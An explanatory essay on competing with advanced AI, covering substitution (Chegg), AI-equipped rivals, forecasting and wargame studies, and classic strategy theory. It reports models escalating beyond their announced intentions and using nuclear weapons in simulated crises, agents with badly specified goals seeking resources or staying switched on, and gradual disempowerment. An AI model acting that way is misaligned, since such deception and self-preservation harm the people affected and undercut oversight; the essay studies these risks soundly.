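# How strategists and organisations should plan for competition with advanced AI systems

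## What it means to compete with advanced AI

Strategy is the choice of actions to reach a goal when others will respond to those actions. A general planning an advance has to consider how the defender will respond, whereas a farmer deciding when to sow mostly has to consider the weather, which will be the same whatever the farmer does. Management scholars define strategy a little more loosely. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the opening essay of a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, reduces most of their definitions to selecting actions that will bring about a desired future. Alfred Chandler described that future as a goal achieved, Michael Porter as a valuable position and Richard Rumelt as a problem resolved. Under either definition, a strategist needs beliefs about cause and effect, such as which investments will produce which results, and other people's responses are a large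 part of why those beliefs turn out wrong. For example, a price cut that would win customers if competitors ignored it may only start a price war if they respond.

Advanced AI systems are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of skilled intellectual work at least as well as trained people. Most are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction, using the result of each step to choose the next. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a language model generates outputs, an agent adds machinery for choosing and executing actions, and the organisation that deploys the agent supplies the tools and permissions. A model that is harmless in a test environment can therefore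 have serious consequences once someone connects it to a bank account.

Training and running these systems takes compute (processing power), and a party's supply of it limits both how good its AI can be and how many agents it can run at once. By December 2026, the best systems on public sale could do research-level mathematics. As agents, working alone or in large teams, they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading developers had stronger unreleased models, and their methods for making any of these models behave as intended were imperfect.

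### Four kinds of contest

People use the phrase "competing with AI" for four situations that have rather little in common.

The most familiar kind of competition is with a rival organisation that has better AI. C.H. Robinson is an American freight broker, which finds trucks, ships and aircraft for companies that have goods to move. In October 2026 it introduced AI agents for international freight, which cut the time needed to quote a price from days to minutes, according to ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026). The company's announcement, *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026* (Ohlemeier, 2026), had already attributed that spring's gains in market share to its AI programme. Its adjusted gross profit per tonne of air freight then rose 28.5 percent in the third quarter, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson reports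 air freight profit growth* (2026). This is a company's account of its own success, and freight margins rise and fall with the shipping market, so these figures don't show how much AI contributed. Still, other brokers sell the same service to the same customers, and a customer who gets a good quote within minutes may not wait days for another. A competing broker needs to be quick and cheap enough to keep its customers, and buying or building similar AI is a reasonable way to do that, even if it isn't the best AI available.

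A company can lose much of its business when AI is a cheaper substitute for what it sells. Chegg, an American company, charged students roughly $20 a month for homework help, drawing on a large library of answered questions. Then ChatGPT began answering the same questions for free. Rijo (2026), in *Chegg loses 61% of web visits as chatbots gain 90.82% YoY*, reports a study of 9,531 online tools, running to April 2026, in which visits fell by 61 percent for Chegg and 22.5 percent for translation tools, while visits to chatbots nearly doubled. According to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026), Chegg's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 40 percent lower than a year earlier. Revenue from its academic business halved, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million, while revenue from its job-skills training, which chatbots replace less directly, fell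 by only 6 percent.

Chegg could have beaten every other homework service and still lost its students to ChatGPT. This suggests a rough test for telling the two situations apart, which is to ask where the customers would go if an organisation's strongest conventional competitor closed. If C.H. Robinson closed, its customers would need another broker, but Chegg's former subscribers would keep using ChatGPT even if every other homework service closed.

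Chegg first responded to ChatGPT as though it were competing with another paid service. In April 2023 it announced CheggMate, a study assistant that ran on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that a Morgan Stanley analyst was already unsure the tool would save the company. *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock* (Lutz, 2025) describes the plan to train the assistant on Chegg's own verified answers, which was meant to make it more personal and trustworthy than a general chatbot. This might well have worked against a rival subscription service with a clever new assistant, but Chegg was competing with a free product, and many students did not think the difference was worth $20 a month. By October 2025 the company was cutting 388 jobs, about 45 percent of its staff. One case cannot show that matching a substitute's technology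 always fails, and the causes here are hard to separate. Chegg also lost visitors because search engines had begun to display AI-written answers above the links to its pages, and an outsider cannot tell how good CheggMate was.

An organisation competing against a substitute wins if it finds something that people will still pay for, or if it shrinks in a controlled way while it looks. For Chegg, winning would probably not have meant growth, and certainly not a larger share of the market for paid homework answers. By that standard, its recent results are less dismal than the fall in revenue implies. Its quarterly loss narrowed from $17.5 million to $4.7 million over the year, and it ended September with $43.6 million in cash and investments. The news site Business Insider, which has lost search traffic to AI answers, is trying to change what it sells. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff as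 AI answers shrink its traffic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the site is cutting about a quarter of its staff and reorganising around franchises that individual journalists lead. It announced this in December 2026, so there are no results to judge yet.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A freight broker that took AI for a substitute and wound itself down would abandon customers who still want their goods moved by somebody. (If those customers' own AI agents start booking trucks directly, the broker will be facing a substitute after all. An organisation can pass from one situation to the other without any change in its own business.)

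In a third kind of contest, the AI agents themselves pursue aims that conflict with one's own. Sometimes these are the aims of whoever sent the agents. In *AI as Strategist*, the political scientist Mazarr (2026) imagines governments that let AI agents guide their policy. Each agent judges the intentions of foreign governments that also follow agents' advice. One state's agent might interpret a naval exercise as preparation for an attack and respond within minutes. Leaders on both sides may be afraid to step in because the exchange is moving faster than they can follow. The scenario is speculative, and Mazarr describes the small chatbot trials behind it as anecdotal. In other cases, nobody intended the conflict. An agent with a badly specified objective may find that having extra resources or staying switched on helps it complete the task. Sienicki and Sienicki note that this requires no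 hostility and is not inevitable, since it depends on the system and the constraints on it.

Success against agents of this sort is hard to see because it consists largely of harm that didn't happen, either because someone limited what the agent could reach or because they came to terms with the people behind it. Habits that serve a freight broker well can be dangerous here. A broker can sensibly give its own agents more authority so that they can quote as fast as a competitor's, but when armed states do the same, they remove the pauses in which somebody might have noticed a mistake.

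The last kind of contest has no opponent. The freight broker discussed earlier might hand quoting over to AI agents, then the choice of carriers, then the pricing rules, and eventually the decision about which customers to drop. Each step saves money, and the company stays ahead of rival brokers on the measures that matter in competition between them. But after ten years, nobody on the staff can price a shipment unaided, and the managers approve recommendations they cannot check. Precautions against hostile agents would not have caught this, because nobody attacked the company and no agent disobeyed an instruction.

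Writers on AI risk call the society-wide version of this gradual disempowerment. In the stages Sienicki and Sienicki describe, important decisions pass to AI systems, people's real influence over events declines, and eventually people lose any realistic means of getting it back. This could happen while everyone stays alive and prosperous. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, they add, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Winning therefore means still being able to change course, which a profit-and-loss account does not measure.

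Each of these four situations already had its own literature before AI. Strategic management studies how firms gain and keep an advantage over rivals. Economics explains how a cheap substitute affects prices and wages, and when bargains hold. Military strategy deals with opponents who intend harm and with conflicts that escalate though neither side wants them to. Writing on the long-term future is about who or what will control events a century from now. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, is useful in all four.

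In this literature, complementarity means that people and AI each contribute something the other lacks, so combining them can add value. *Can AI Do Strategy?* credits machines with breadth and speed, and people with a grasp of context and of cause and effect. Deep uncertainty means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the model of how outcomes arise. A university deciding whether to build a new school of translation faces deep uncertainty because its advisers may disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2035 and about whether more capable AI would raise or lower the demand for human translators.

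### Skill at tasks and strategic competence

It is hard to tell how formidable an AI opponent is from how well it performs tasks. The board game Stratego illustrates the difficulty. Each player tries to capture the other's flag without seeing what the opposing pieces are, so players have to reason about what their opponent is hiding. *Superhuman AI for Stratego* (Sokota et al., 2025) describes a program that cost a few thousand dollars to build and plays far better than the best humans. It learned by playing against itself and adjusting towards the choices that won, and it also searches ahead before it moves.

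Within the game, this fully meets the definition of strategy, because the program chooses its actions with an opponent's replies in view. But the rules of Stratego never change, the legal moves are known, nobody disputes who has won, and the program can play as many practice games as its owners will pay for. A company deciding on a merger has none of these advantages. *Can AI Do Strategy?* observes that in business, conditions shift, competitors react, people game the measures of success, and the biggest decisions produce the least feedback.

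Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate task capability from strategic competence, the ability to anticipate how others will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when the first attempt fails. The two overlap, but a system can have a great deal of one and little of the other. The Stratego program lacks, among other things, a model of its own situation, and a program can be unbeatable at Stratego without one. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, uses the term "big-picture strategic awareness" for a model of the world that includes facts about the system itself, such as that it runs on hardware and stops running if someone switches the hardware off.

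*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post by benwr on the forum LessWrong, gives the most demanding version of the idea. It proposes that people worried about AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, defined as AI agents "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". The comparison is with leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen, together with the organisations around them. The skills include predicting what people and groups will do, persuading and manipulating them, delegating, building coalitions, and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting to events. Many other abilities don't matter, because an agent that lacks them can hire someone who has them. For example, an agent that cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay somebody who can. Benwr thinks AI agents will not threaten humanity's survival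 until they reach at least human level at this kind of action, but probably will soon afterwards.

For a planner, the threshold matters mainly where agents have conflicting aims. Organisations can be harmed without such a conflict. Chegg lost half its academic revenue to chatbots that had no plan involving Chegg, and the freight broker's staff forgot how to price a shipment without any adversary being involved.

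One reader of the post objected that people will have AI helpers too, so the standard set by "the best groups of humans" will keep rising, and AI might never pass it however powerful it becomes. benwr agreed that the standard moves and that people could in principle stay ahead, but had little hope of it, because most of what strengthens people would also be available to AI agents. Another reader imagined a small agent on a laptop, with bad goals and no restrictions but hardly any money, and doubted that humanity would have lost on the day someone switched it on. The reply was that the definition covers action as well as reasoning, so an agent qualifies only if it has the means to act on a par with the most capable human groups. The reader still doubted that good strategy would let an agent dominate quickly, but conceded that one with $10 billion to spend could do a fair bit of damage.

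Counting an agent's resources preserves the definition but makes the threshold harder to measure. Nobody can then establish whether an agent is strategically superhuman by examining the agent alone, because the answer also depends on its budget, its permissions and the people who will do what it asks. Even a good test of strategic reasoning covers only part of what makes an agent a serious opponent, and benwr admits that the concept is still vague. But the definition is useful to planners because it includes things they can control. An organisation can decide what its own agents may spend and sign, even though it has no say over how well a model on general sale can reason.

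## Testing how well AI systems do strategy

An organisation can test for itself how well a commercially available model reasons, but the results depend on the task. Forecasting next month's sales and inventing a new kind of shop are both strategic work, and a model may be excellent at one and of little use for the other.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* sorts strategy work by how much understanding of cause and effect it requires. It uses a four-level scheme called the causal ladder, which extends an idea of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

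| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | What will happen if things go on as they are? | Hiring staff to match forecast sales |
| Intervene | What will happen if we take a familiar action? | Handing out discount coupons |
| Extrapolate | What would happen if we tried something that has worked elsewhere? | Apple designing its own laptop chips after doing so for phones |
| Build a new model | What would make an entirely new kind of business possible? | Sam Walton planning Walmart |

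Predicting an outcome is different from knowing how an intervention would change it. For example, analysts at a delivery company such as DoorDash might notice that customers with coupons order more often. They can use this pattern to forecast orders, but it isn't enough to justify offering more coupons, because many of those customers might have ordered anyway.

There is less evidence for rows further down the table. A company can check a sales forecast within weeks, but nobody could have scored Walton's plan until he had spent years opening shops, and nobody can score a plan that is never pursued. Most of the good evidence is therefore about prediction.

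The ladder also doesn't account for whether an opponent is responding. A test without opponents can show that an AI system is a good analyst, but a planner who faces a rival also needs to know how well the system does when an opponent responds.

### Forecasts with no answer to look up

Many business questions make poor tests of foresight because the model may already have read the answer. A language model can correctly analyse whether Apple should have made a phone, for example, without any foresight. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided this problem by asking models questions that had no answers yet. It used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards products that people hope to make. All 30 launched after the models' training data ended and were still collecting pledges in the autumn of 2025.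 The models were asked which would raise the most.

Each model saw two projects at a time, as anonymous summaries of about 500 words that left out the money raised so far. It wrote a short analysis and picked one of the two projects. The 30 projects made 435 pairs, and each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. About 20 models took part, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while a camera recorded them. The researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before anyone knew the results.

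The score was the correlation between the predicted order and the final one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, and several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The three investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19. Put another way, Gemini picked the bigger earner in 79 percent of pairs and the best investor in 67 percent. (The paper also gives the investor's figure as 60 percent, but 67 fits the correlation better.)

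Gemini's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, with a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. That comparison also slightly favours Gemini, because it was the best of about 20 models, while the investor was the best of only three people. A second round with 26 new projects and no human entrants gave somewhat lower correlations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

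The choice of score matters, because somebody who can fund five projects doesn't need the other 25 in the right order. The managers' collective top five raised 85 percent as much as the true top five, while the best investor's top five raised only 50 percent as much. On this measure the managers did about as well as many of the best models, even though they had ranked the full list very poorly. Most of their mistakes were in how they ordered the mediocre projects.

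This test measured only prediction, and its conditions suited language models. GPT-5 had written the summaries, and the managers could not question the founders or handle a prototype. The amount raised on Kickstarter is also only a rough guide to whether a business will succeed. Within those limits, the result is strong evidence that a good model can screen written proposals better than most people. *Can AI Do Strategy?* similarly reports that machine-learning models trained on past company takeovers beat human decision-makers at predicting the stock market's reaction to deals.

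All the models in the tournament date from 2025 or earlier. The same test cannot fairly assess newer models, because the fundraising totals are now public and may be in their training data.

### Choosing actions and borrowing ideas

Business simulations test models on their actions rather than their predictions. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), Allen and McDonald tested language models in a simulation with irreversible moves and late, unreliable feedback. Csaszar and colleagues cite the study as showing that models outperform people in simplified simulations with well-defined payoffs. *Can AI Do Strategy?* also reports impressive progress from one model to the next, except that the most advanced models had become worse at managing uncertainty.

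The simulation had no real contest among several competitors and no office politics, and the models could not work as agents. Any simulation also scores actions by a formula that someone chose. A model that does well has found actions that score well under that formula, and these will work in a real market only to the extent that the formula resembles that market.

The best evidence on extrapolation comes from Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), who compared how well people and eight language models found past cases analogous to a business problem. People often overlooked useful cases but seldom misapplied one. The models rarely missed a useful case but proposed many that sounded coherent and did not fit. A company should therefore expect a rival's AI to notice most of the ideas worth borrowing from other industries. When it tests its own AI adviser, it should count bad analogies as well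 as good ones, because someone will have to spend time rejecting the bad ones.

### Opponents who respond

Players in the Colonel Blotto game try to make each other's forecasts wrong, which nobody was trying to do to the forecasters in the Kickstarter tournament. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) used a version in which two candidates each secretly divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

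Every plan loses to some other plan. A candidate who makes about 11 trips to every state will lose to one who skips one state and makes 12 trips to each of the other eight. The second candidate will lose to one who skips two states and makes 14 trips to each of the other seven. A good plan therefore depends on what the other entrants are likely to do, and thinking too many steps ahead of them can be as bad as not thinking at all.

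The researchers ran three tournaments. In the largest, 207 plans from human volunteers and 207 from 26 language models each played every other plan once. People took all of the top ten places, both in this tournament and in a smaller one with only a few models. The most successful human approach was to compete seriously in five states and send a few trips to each of the other four, in case the opponent had neglected them. The models relied heavily on obvious numbers. Of their entries, 43 percent ended in 1, compared with under 19 percent of the human entries.

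The four best models at this game, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3, averaged between 268 and 294 points out of a possible 413. The published scores imply that the average human plan earned about 238, so these models beat the typical person but lost to the best people. Small, cheap models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 67, pulled down the average for all 26 models. That average is therefore of little use to a company whose competitor can afford the best model.

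The format may also have hurt the models' performance. They had no practice rounds, and the prompt asked for the nine numbers before the explanation. The Stratego program, by contrast, became superhuman by playing against itself. Dagaev and colleagues accept that other prompts or some feedback could change the result. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. The human plans are now public, so if the test were rerun, a newer model's training data might include the winning ones.

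Blotto is over after one move, so nobody can build a reputation or exploit one. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises, most of which lasted many turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously, choosing from actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

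Some of the results support classic ideas about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that weapons give a state bargaining power only if others believe it might use them. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models despite having the larger nuclear arsenal, apparently because its opponents learned that it would hold back. Claude used its reputation more cleverly. When the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels of conflict it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust.

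Other results fit the theory poorly. Threats are supposed to make opponents back down, but the other side de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves. At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, which suggests that the strong reluctance that has restrained governments since 1945 did not restrain the models. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

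Payne also argues that two sides that believe each other's threats may go to war faster, whereas deterrence theory predicts caution. The evidence for this is thin. When Claude played against itself, with high credibility on both sides, the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But when GPT-5.2 played itself with equally high credibility, the game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

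Critics object, with good reason, that the rules drove the escalation. Much of their evidence is in Payne's own appendix. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The victory conditions did not reward keeping the peace. The history podcast Harvest of Mars quotes a scenario that allowed no partial victory and treated failure to control the territory by turn 15 as "total loss". A player who takes such instructions at face value has little reason to compromise.

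The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the game's simulated accidents. The software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing a nuclear-level move with one up to three steps more severe, and it never substituted a milder one. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move.

The scoring explains why escalation won games, but not all of the models' behaviour. Under the same scoring, GPT-5.2 held back until it lost in the open-ended games, but its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent in games with a deadline. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the scenario may also have contributed to the change. The larger problem is that the games had no human players. People who had been told that second place meant total loss might also have used nuclear weapons, so the games cannot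 show that AI is more warlike than people are. They are better evidence that a deadline can greatly change how the same model plays.

Experiments with some newer models suggest the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the victim could not retaliate. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. GPT-5.2, which had been very restrained in Payne's open-ended games, launched at least 93 percent of the time in every version.

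Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, removed the scoring and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend a course of action in expert-written scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8 and 23 percent of the time. These were single questions with no opponent, so the study does not replicate Payne's games, but the lower figures are what one would expect if the rules of those games had produced much of the nuclear escalation in them.

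In the same study, researchers asked each model every question five times, shuffling the options. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. A leader who asked once would have received a clear recommendation, with no sign that the model might answer differently the next time.

### Whether AI can invent a strategy

None of these experiments tests whether AI can devise a new kind of business. The strategy scholar Teppo Felin thinks that AI cannot do strategy at all, for a reason that has little to do with how good current models are. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, he argues that AI finds correlations in records of the past and recombines them, whereas a strategist has to reason about how to cause something that isn't in those records. Felin and Zenger wrote in 2018 that innovative strategies "depend more on novel, well-reasoned theories than on well-crunched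 numbers". On this view, AI could not have come up with the idea for Walmart from data about the shops of 1960, however much data it had.

Felipe Csaszar, one of the researchers behind the Kickstarter study, replies that the main obstacle is scoring. If researchers can make strategy verifiable enough, AI systems can learn which present actions lead to value later. The progress of AI in mathematics fits this account, because a mathematician can check a proof without waiting years for an outcome. The editors of the journal issue think that how much authority organisations give to AI will also depend largely on whether anybody can check its work.

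The Kickstarter result counts against a strict version of Felin's argument. The projects were new, and a system that could only repeat old patterns should have had more trouble ranking them. But most were presumably new only in the way that most products are, and people had invented them. Csaszar and colleagues concede that, with short feedback cycles and standardised summaries, the task may not have required any new theory. A useful follow-up would rerun the tournament with the most unusual ventures in a separate group. If Felin is right, the models' lead should be smaller in that group.

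Where real feedback is slow, Csaszar and colleagues suggest building simulated markets for AI systems to practise in, much as robots train in simulation before they work in the real world. This could help with familiar kinds of competition. It is harder to see how it would produce another Walmart, because whoever builds the simulator has to decide in advance how shops and customers behave, and Walton succeeded by finding an arrangement that other retailers had not considered. Felin is right that nobody has shown an AI system finding such an arrangement, but the argument from training data doesn't settle whether one could.

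### How an organisation can run its own test

Most of the Kickstarter design is easy to copy. For example, a freight broker might want to know whether to trust an AI adviser about shipping rates.

1. Choose a question whose answer doesn't exist yet and will arrive whatever the organisation decides. The broker could take 40 shipping routes and ask which will see the largest rise in rates over the next three months. Asking which customers to pursue would work less well, because the broker would never learn what the rejected customers were worth.

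2. Fix the score before anyone makes a forecast. If the broker will act on only five routes, it should score the top five.

3. Give people and the AI the same written information about each route. A later round can let the staff telephone shipping lines and let the AI search the web, which is closer to how they would really work, but then the broker won't know whether better judgement or better information made the difference.

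4. Compare people alone, AI alone and people with AI. It is also worth including a crude rule, such as assuming that last quarter's rises will continue. The people working alone must not quietly consult a chatbot. Csaszar and colleagues caught some of this by hiding instructions in the text that only an AI would follow.

5. Put each question to the AI several times, with the options in a different order, and keep every answer.

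6. Store the forecasts in a dated file that nobody can edit, and score them when the results arrive. Repeat the exercise with new questions, since 30 or 40 routes will reveal only large differences.

Organisations are likely to skip testing the AI on its own, because they don't intend to use it that way. But without that test, the broker might see that managers with AI beat managers without it, and miss that the AI alone would have beaten both. Combining Gemini's Kickstarter ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, below Gemini's own 0.74. Talking with the AI doesn't necessarily help either. In an experiment by Kanis and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, people with a language model considered more factors in less depth, and their foresight did not improve.

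This procedure tests predictions. To test advice about actions, the broker could let the AI set discounts for a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the profits from the two halves. To test advice about a competitor, it could run an exercise in which some of its staff play the competitor, and have a second team of people take the AI's role under the same rules for comparison. The broker should then change the deadline and the scoring and see whether the advice changes with them. For a new business idea, about the best it can do is ask experts to judge proposals without knowing who wrote them. That measures whether experts like an idea, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the idea works.

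Such a test also gives some information about rivals. The broker cannot examine a competitor's system, but it can test the best model on sale, which the competitor can buy too. The result is a minimum estimate of how good the competitor's advice could be, since the competitor may also have private data or a better way of using the model.

Organisations can test an AI system on old cases without waiting for the outcome. But if the broker asks a model to forecast shipping rates for the spring of 2020, the model may well have been trained on text about the pandemic, and removing names and dates won't help if the other details identify the case. This kind of leak makes an AI system look better than it is, and the organisation may not discover that the system gives poor advice until it starts asking about the future.

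Relying on results from an outdated model causes the opposite error, which is easy to make with the studies above. Payne's games, published in 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4, although the Kickstarter tournament had already included its successor in autumn 2025. A manager who cites the Blotto result in December 2026 as proof that people are better strategists is relying on models at least a year old. But a newer model may not be better at everything, given the decline that Allen and McDonald found in handling uncertainty. The broker should record the exact model and settings beside every score, and rerun the test when either changes.

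## What existing strategy theory offers, and where its assumptions fail

The best-known theories of strategy predate modern AI and were written with human opponents in mind. Armies get hungry, statesmen fear disgrace, and companies take years to change their habits. Much of the theory is still useful against AI, because any opponent that pursues a goal with limited means has to respond to what others do. But a theory becomes unreliable where it depends on the opponent getting tired, becoming afraid or learning slowly.

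### Friction and knowledge of the enemy

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, defined war as an act of force to make an opponent do one's will. On this view, an army wins by ending the enemy's willingness to resist, which can survive a defeat on the battlefield or collapse without one. Clausewitz also explained that war plans go wrong because fear, exhaustion, false reports and bad luck cause small failures that add up, which he called friction.

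Fear and exhaustion are human problems, so an AI commander might face less friction. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, takes this idea to its limit by imagining AI systems far more intelligent than any person. Two such commanders might calculate who would win a battle instead of fighting it, and might even destroy their own forces to match the result. Clausewitz had considered this "war by algebra" and thought it impossible, because people fight with passion. Compagnoni adds that no commander's picture of events can be exact, and that a human opponent could ignore the calculation and force the machine to fight. Each side would also have a reason to exaggerate its strength before the calculation.

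The systems that armies use today fall well short of this. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), an article in the US *Naval War College Review*, argues that new technology reduces some kinds of friction, amplifies others and may introduce new ones. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, gives an example from the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026. Using a program called Maven Smart System, the attackers struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours. On the first day they also bombed a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International traced the strike to outdated intelligence, an error that no AI program had detected.

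Sun Tzu advised generals to know the enemy and themselves. Knowing the enemy is easier in one respect when the enemy relies on AI, because anyone can test a model that is on general sale.

But this knowledge goes out of date quickly, because developers can work on an AI system's weaknesses sooner than a human opponent usually drops a bad habit. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) describes a poker contest in which professional players sometimes found situations that a program called Libratus handled badly. Its developers ran calculations on those situations overnight.

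Some weaknesses come from narrow experience, and these may be harder to fix quickly. OpenAI once let an audience choose the characters for its team of AI agents in the computer game Dota 2. The audience chose a poor set, and the agents kept using their familiar tactics, which didn't suit those characters. These were specialised game programs, so a general-purpose model in 2026 won't necessarily share their faults. But the case suggests studying an AI opponent in unfamiliar conditions as well as its usual ones.

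### Threats, focal points and counters

Schelling showed that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up some of its options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows that the army will have to fight. Such commitments work only if the opponent notices them, believes them and wants to avoid the consequences.

An AI agent might not want to avoid the things that people fear. For example, threatening to switch off one copy will achieve little if another copy will finish the job. But even without feelings, an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to take account of anything that would stop it from reaching that goal. A threat can also target the agent's owners, who may fear a lawsuit. These threats may still fail, and in Payne's nuclear games, threats usually failed to make the models back down.

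AI could in principle make an organisation's own commitments more credible. A buyer might hand a negotiation to an agent that has no authority to exceed a fixed price. But the seller has to believe that nobody will change the agent's instructions, and that is much easier to do than reversing a physical commitment such as burning a bridge.

Schelling also studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk. He asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, and a majority chose Grand Central Station. He called such an obvious choice a focal point. Focal points depend on a shared background, since each person has to guess what will seem obvious to the other.

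Language models learned from human writing, so they share much of that background, but the choice they treat as obvious can differ from ours. In the Colonel Blotto tournament, the models chose numbers ending in 1 more than twice as often as people did. The gap may be wider for agents that learned only by playing against themselves. Scharre notes that in Diplomacy, a board game that requires cooperation, developers must train agents on human data for the agents to work with human players. A negotiator dealing with another party's agent should therefore spell out terms that two people in the same trade would take for granted.

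The military strategist Edward Luttwak argued that opponents learn to counter methods that succeed. An army might do well to advance along a bad mountain road because the defenders are guarding the good one. If it does this twice, the defenders will start guarding the bad road too. This reasoning holds for any opponent that learns, so it applies to AI at least as well as to people.

A successful method stops working sooner against AI systems. An army may need months to understand a defeat, write new instructions and retrain its soldiers, whereas a developer can improve a model once and send the new version to every user. The method stops working even sooner if it is made public. A freight broker that explains its pricing method at a conference should assume that competitors' AI systems will read the transcript, and that a competitor can ask its model for the best response.

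Many models do not learn from their own defeats until somebody updates them, so a trick might work on the same agent for weeks. A team of human buyers would probably have discussed it and stopped falling for it by then. Planners need to know how the opponent's system gets its updates, because that determines whether the opponent will take a day or half a year to counter the trick.

### How the weak win, and who gets tired

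*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) uses the 1974 world heavyweight title fight between Muhammad Ali and George Foreman to introduce a theory of why powerful states lose wars to weak opponents. Foreman was a much harder puncher, but Ali leaned against the ropes and let Foreman hit him. The elastic ropes absorbed much of the force, Foreman was worn out by the fifth round, and Ali knocked him down in the eighth.

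Arreguín-Toft examined wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments. He then classed each side's strategy as direct if it attacked the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its army, or indirect if it attacked the enemy's will to fight. An indirect strategy means guerrilla warfare for the weaker side. For the stronger side, it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all by attacking civilians.

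The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they used opposite approaches. The opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, 4.86 years on average against 2.69. Guerrillas, for example, give up territory to gain time. Arreguín-Toft thinks this delay defeats the stronger side, because it expects a quick victory and its public or ruling elite loses patience when none comes.

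The statistics are less solid than they look. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013) reviews a later book in which Arreguín-Toft extended the data to 2003. The two sides used opposite approaches in only 22 of the book's 173 wars. The percentages imply that the weaker side won about 14 of these, compared with 35 of the same-approach wars. So most of the weaker side's victories came in wars that the theory predicts it will lose. Its success rate in same-approach wars also rose from 7 percent in the early nineteenth century to 32 percent after 1950, so something other than the choice of approach must have been helping it.

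States do not choose their strategies at random either. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people willing to support them, and a country with both might be hard to conquer whatever strategy it chose. The review also notes that, by Arreguín-Toft's own account, the United States had beaten the Vietnamese communists militarily by 1969, yet left without winning the war. This suggests that willingness to keep fighting mattered more than the match between strategies.

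That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the theory against AI. If Foreman had been a machine, he would have punched as hard in the eighth round as in the first, and leaning on the ropes would have failed. An essay from the Hoover Institution quotes the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh telling a stronger enemy that "in the end, you will tire of it first". This threat is weaker against a state that sends robots, because fewer of its soldiers die. According to Scharre, a professional player of the computer game StarCraft II remarked, after facing the program AlphaStar, on how much his play relied on forcing opponents into mistakes.

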